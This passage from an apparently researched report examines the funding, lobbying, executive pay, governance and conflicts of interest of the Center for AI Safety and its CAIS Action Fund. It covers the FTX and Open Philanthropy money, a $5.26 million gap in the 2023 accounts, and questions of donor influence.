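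Total spending fell by 12% in 2024. Lucido, a database of nonprofit pay, lists seven salaried positions for that year, with combined pay of about $1.36 million, or 19% of CAIS's spending. Three of the seven were research engineers, who earned between $144,000 and $192,000.

### The Action Fund's income and lobbying

The CAIS Action Fund files its own returns, so its money is not in the table above. It raised $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139, none of it on outside lobbyists. In 2024 its revenue rose to $3,577,153 and its spending to $2,394,762, according to Siviq, a site that republishes tax-return data. It ended that year with $1,762,122, enough for about nine months of spending at the 2024 rate.

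The Action Fund had only four employees in 2024 and spent most of its money on outside firms:

| Action Fund spending, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside lobbyists | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $765,098 |
| Staff pay and benefits | $570,202 |
| Everything else | $81,311 |

The lobbying line excludes the time the Action Fund's own staff spent on legislation, so the full cost of its lobbying was probably higher. That year the Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

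Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists about $420,000 of federal lobbying for 2025: $310,000 in-house and $110,000 through the firm Michael Best. The wiki's automatic check marked this "unverifiable" because it found only the search form of the Senate's lobbying database. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that overall lobbying fell, because it excludes work in the states.

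### Fitting FTX and Open Philanthropy into 2022

The next three calculations are inferences from published totals, and CAIS has not confirmed any of them.

FTX's reported transfers and Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant total at least $11.66 million, about $5 million more than all the contributions CAIS reported for 2022. CAIS held so little cash at the end of that year that its accounts can include only one of these two sums.

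The most likely explanation is still that the grant belongs to 2023. Without it, known gifts that could belong to 2023 total at most $9.8 million, which leaves $6.3 million of that year's revenue unexplained. Including the grant reduces the unexplained part to about $1.2 million. Longterm Wiki also dates CAIS's tax-exempt status to January 2023. Private foundations often wait for that status before giving, because they have extra duties to supervise grants to groups without it.

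If this is right, FTX supplied nearly all of CAIS's money in 2022, and all other donors together gave at most $158,500. Good Ventures would have supplied at least 57% of CAIS's revenue in 2023.

Alternatively, FTX's money may never have entered CAIS's own accounts. New charities often use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds their money until they have tax-exempt status. FTX's lawyers might still have described payments to a sponsor as transfers to CAIS. There is no direct evidence of this arrangement.

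### The missing $5.26 million in 2023

CAIS's net assets at the start of 2023 plus that year's surplus come to $13,798,042, but CAIS reported year-end net assets of $8,538,240, which is $5,259,802 less. The 2024 figures add up exactly, so the discrepancy is confined to the 2023 return.

Form 990 has a section for this. Part XI reconciles net assets from one year to the next and includes changes that bypass ordinary revenue and expenses, such as investment losses and corrections to earlier years. Schedule O explains the less usual ones. Database summaries generally omit both, but the totals still rule out some explanations:

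- **A transfer to the Action Fund.** The Action Fund's entire income for 2023 was $718,870.
- **An investment loss.** CAIS began the year with nearly all its assets in cash, and would have had to lose more than a third of everything it had.
- **A reserve for a repayment that CAIS never made.** CAIS had only about $1 million of debts at the end of 2024. Cancelling a $5 million reserve would normally have pushed its 2024 net assets above the reported figure.

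An accounting correction could explain all but $99,802 of the gap. CAIS may have recorded the $5.16 million grant in 2022, then decided that it belonged in 2023. The grant would then appear in both years' published revenue, and the correction would remove the duplicate from net assets. In that case, the $33 million total would also be too high, and CAIS would have raised about $27.8 million.

But this requires Good Ventures to have paid in 2022, in which case CAIS's accounts could not include FTX's money. The FTX estate worked from the exchange's own records, which are stronger evidence than a near match between two numbers.

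CAIS could instead have returned or written off earlier gifts. FTX's gifts were large enough, but no public record shows a repayment. Part XI should show which explanation is right, since a "prior period adjustment" of about $5 million there would favour the accounting correction.

### Who gave the money in 2024

CAIS received about $9.6 million in contributions in 2024. SFF's recommendations for that year account for about a quarter of that total. Grantable lists several other donors, and the total may also include the exit grant.

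| Possible source of 2024 contributions | Amount |
|---|---|
| SFF recommendations for CAIS | $2,446,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's exit grant | $1,866,559 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,050,540 |
| Georgetown University | $360,869 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $333,333 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $216,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $190,000 |
| Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | $100,000 |
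| Daffy | $50,000 |
| Good Forever Foundation | $1,000 |
| Total | $6,614,301 |

That leaves about $3 million without a known donor, or $4 million if the Silicon Valley Community Foundation money was Tallinn's and the table counts it twice. Some of that money may have come through National Philanthropic Trust, another sponsor of donor-advised funds, which Impala names as a major funder.

The exit grant is the least certain entry, because CAIS could have recorded it in 2023, when Open Philanthropy awarded it. Longterm Wiki lists about $1.9 million from Good Ventures in 2024, which is probably the same grant. Impala lists Good Ventures as a CAIS funder in 2025 but gives no amount. This could be a new gift, or it could be the exit grant under a later date, since grant databases often use the year of a tax filing.

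The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave money for "research to ensure AI safety". The gift was only about 3% of the year's contributions, but CAIS evaluates OpenAI's products. Manifold for Charity, which runs the funding site Manifund, paid for research on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models.

### Directors, officers and pay

| Year | Organisation | People and positions | Pay |
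|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CAIS | Dan Hendrycks, president | $119,465 |
| 2022 | CAIS | Oliver Zhang, co-founder | $0 |
| 2023 | CAIS | Highest-paid position | About $221,000 |
| 2023 | Action Fund | Varun Krovi, director | $80,208 |
| 2023 | Action Fund | Hendrycks, president; Bri Treece, secretary; Kelsey Lawler, then Anthony Barrett, treasurer | $0 |
| 2024 | CAIS | Executive director | About $321,000 |
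| 2024 | CAIS | Policy lead | About $213,000 |
| 2024 | Action Fund | Krovi, executive director | $293,975 |
| 2024 | Action Fund | Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel | $132,280 |
| 2024 | Action Fund | Hendrycks, president | $0 |

Lucido lists CAIS's 2024 pay by job title only, but Hendrycks was executive director. Hendrycks's 2022 pay covers less than nine months. The highest salary at CAIS rose by 45% between 2023 and 2024, though the two salaries may belong to different people.

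Tallinn is both a board member and a major donor. Lucido's data shows two unpaid people on the 2024 return but not their names, so it can't confirm whether he was a director that year.

The policy lead's salary may have gone to Nick Beckstead, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, ran the FTX Future Fund, and later worked as CAIS's policy lead. He now heads the Secure AI Project, a separate policy group. His career links CAIS to two of its largest funders, but he had left both by the time he worked there, so the link is more a sign of how small the field is than of a donor placing someone inside CAIS.

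CAIS has expanded its management since these returns. Josué Estrada joined as chief operating officer and also took on the job of building long-term partnerships with donors. In June 2026 CAIS appointed Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, as president. Phil Lau, a former Google executive, became vice president of operations the same month (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

### How separate the two organisations are

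The Action Fund told the tax authorities that it had no related organisation. It also reported two voting directors in 2024, one of them independent. These must be Krovi and Hendrycks, because the Action Fund's total pay for officers and directors equals Krovi's pay and leaves out Calvin's.

The director counted as independent must be Hendrycks, because Krovi drew a salary from the Action Fund. Form 990 does not treat a director as independent if a related organisation employs him. Hendrycks worked for CAIS, so he counts as independent only if CAIS and the Action Fund are unrelated.

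That may be technically correct. Two nonprofits generally count as related when one controls the other or the same people control both, and Hendrycks held only one of the Action Fund's two votes. Yet auditors included the Action Fund in consolidated accounts, presumably with CAIS, and consolidation normally means that one organisation controls another. The two also list the same website address on their tax forms, and Treece, CAIS's chief operating officer, worked 15 unpaid hours a week as the Action Fund's secretary in 2023. In 2024, the Action Fund also received $98,798 of free services or office space, possibly from CAIS.

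Charities and their lobbying affiliates often share leaders, which is legal provided the charity doesn't subsidise lobbying beyond its own legal limit. The Action Fund's small board is a bigger weakness. The fund requires directors, officers and key employees to disclose conflicts of interest, and says a "disinterested board" approves executive pay. If Krovi were excluded from a decision about his own salary, Hendrycks would be the only board member left to make it.

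Krovi's contract dates from September 2023, before he had any influence over the organisation. The Action Fund therefore relied on a legal rule that exempts fixed pay under a first contract from the usual penalties for overpaying insiders. It also said that management had compared his pay with pay for similar jobs elsewhere.

### Hendrycks's work for AI companies

Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety since 2023. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), he takes a symbolic $1 salary and holds no equity. He later also became an adviser to Scale AI, CAIS's partner on Humanity's Last Exam. CAIS features the Scale AI appointment on its website.

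Giving up pay and shares removes the direct financial conflict, but an adviser may still be reluctant to criticise a company he works with, or may lose access if he does. Kim's move from xAI to CAIS makes that relationship closer.

A sharper dispute arose over Gray Swan AI, a company Hendrycks co-founded that tests and secures AI systems. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 argued that the company could profit from the bill, which his Action Fund was sponsoring. Hendrycks gave up his equity that July, before the legislature's final vote. This answered the complaint about his holdings, although he had owned the stake during part of the campaign for the bill.

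### Do donors shape what CAIS says?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that a few wealthy effective altruists have built a network of groups, including CAIS, to spread fear of human extinction from AI. On this view, agreement among the groups is weak evidence that the danger is real, because the same people pay for many of them.

CAIS's funding was concentrated, with FTX and Open Philanthropy probably supplying most of it in the organisation's first two years. CAIS also used its NeurIPS prize money to influence what other researchers wrote about.

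But donors also choose groups that already share their views. Hendrycks was publishing on AI safety before he founded CAIS, so its donors did not need to persuade him that the subject mattered. However, Open Philanthropy had already supported his doctorate through a fellowship, which weakens this argument. The signatories of CAIS's statement on extinction risk also included many researchers with no financial reason to please its donors.

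CAIS kept warning about catastrophic risks after the exit grant, and its affiliate went on to sponsor SB 1047. This is a better test of Open Philanthropy's influence, because if its money had kept CAIS on its message, losing that money should have changed the message. CAIS could afford to continue because it still raised more than it spent in 2024, and Impala reports that no single funder supplied half of its revenue.

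Tallinn has more potential influence than any other known donor today, especially over the Action Fund. The grants SFF recommended for the Action Fund in 2024 equal 74% of the contributions it received that year, compared with about a quarter for CAIS. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so he may have a financial interest in how governments regulate AI companies. No public evidence shows that he has dictated a policy position to either organisation, but the Action Fund would find it hard to replace his money quickly if he withdrew it over a disagreement.
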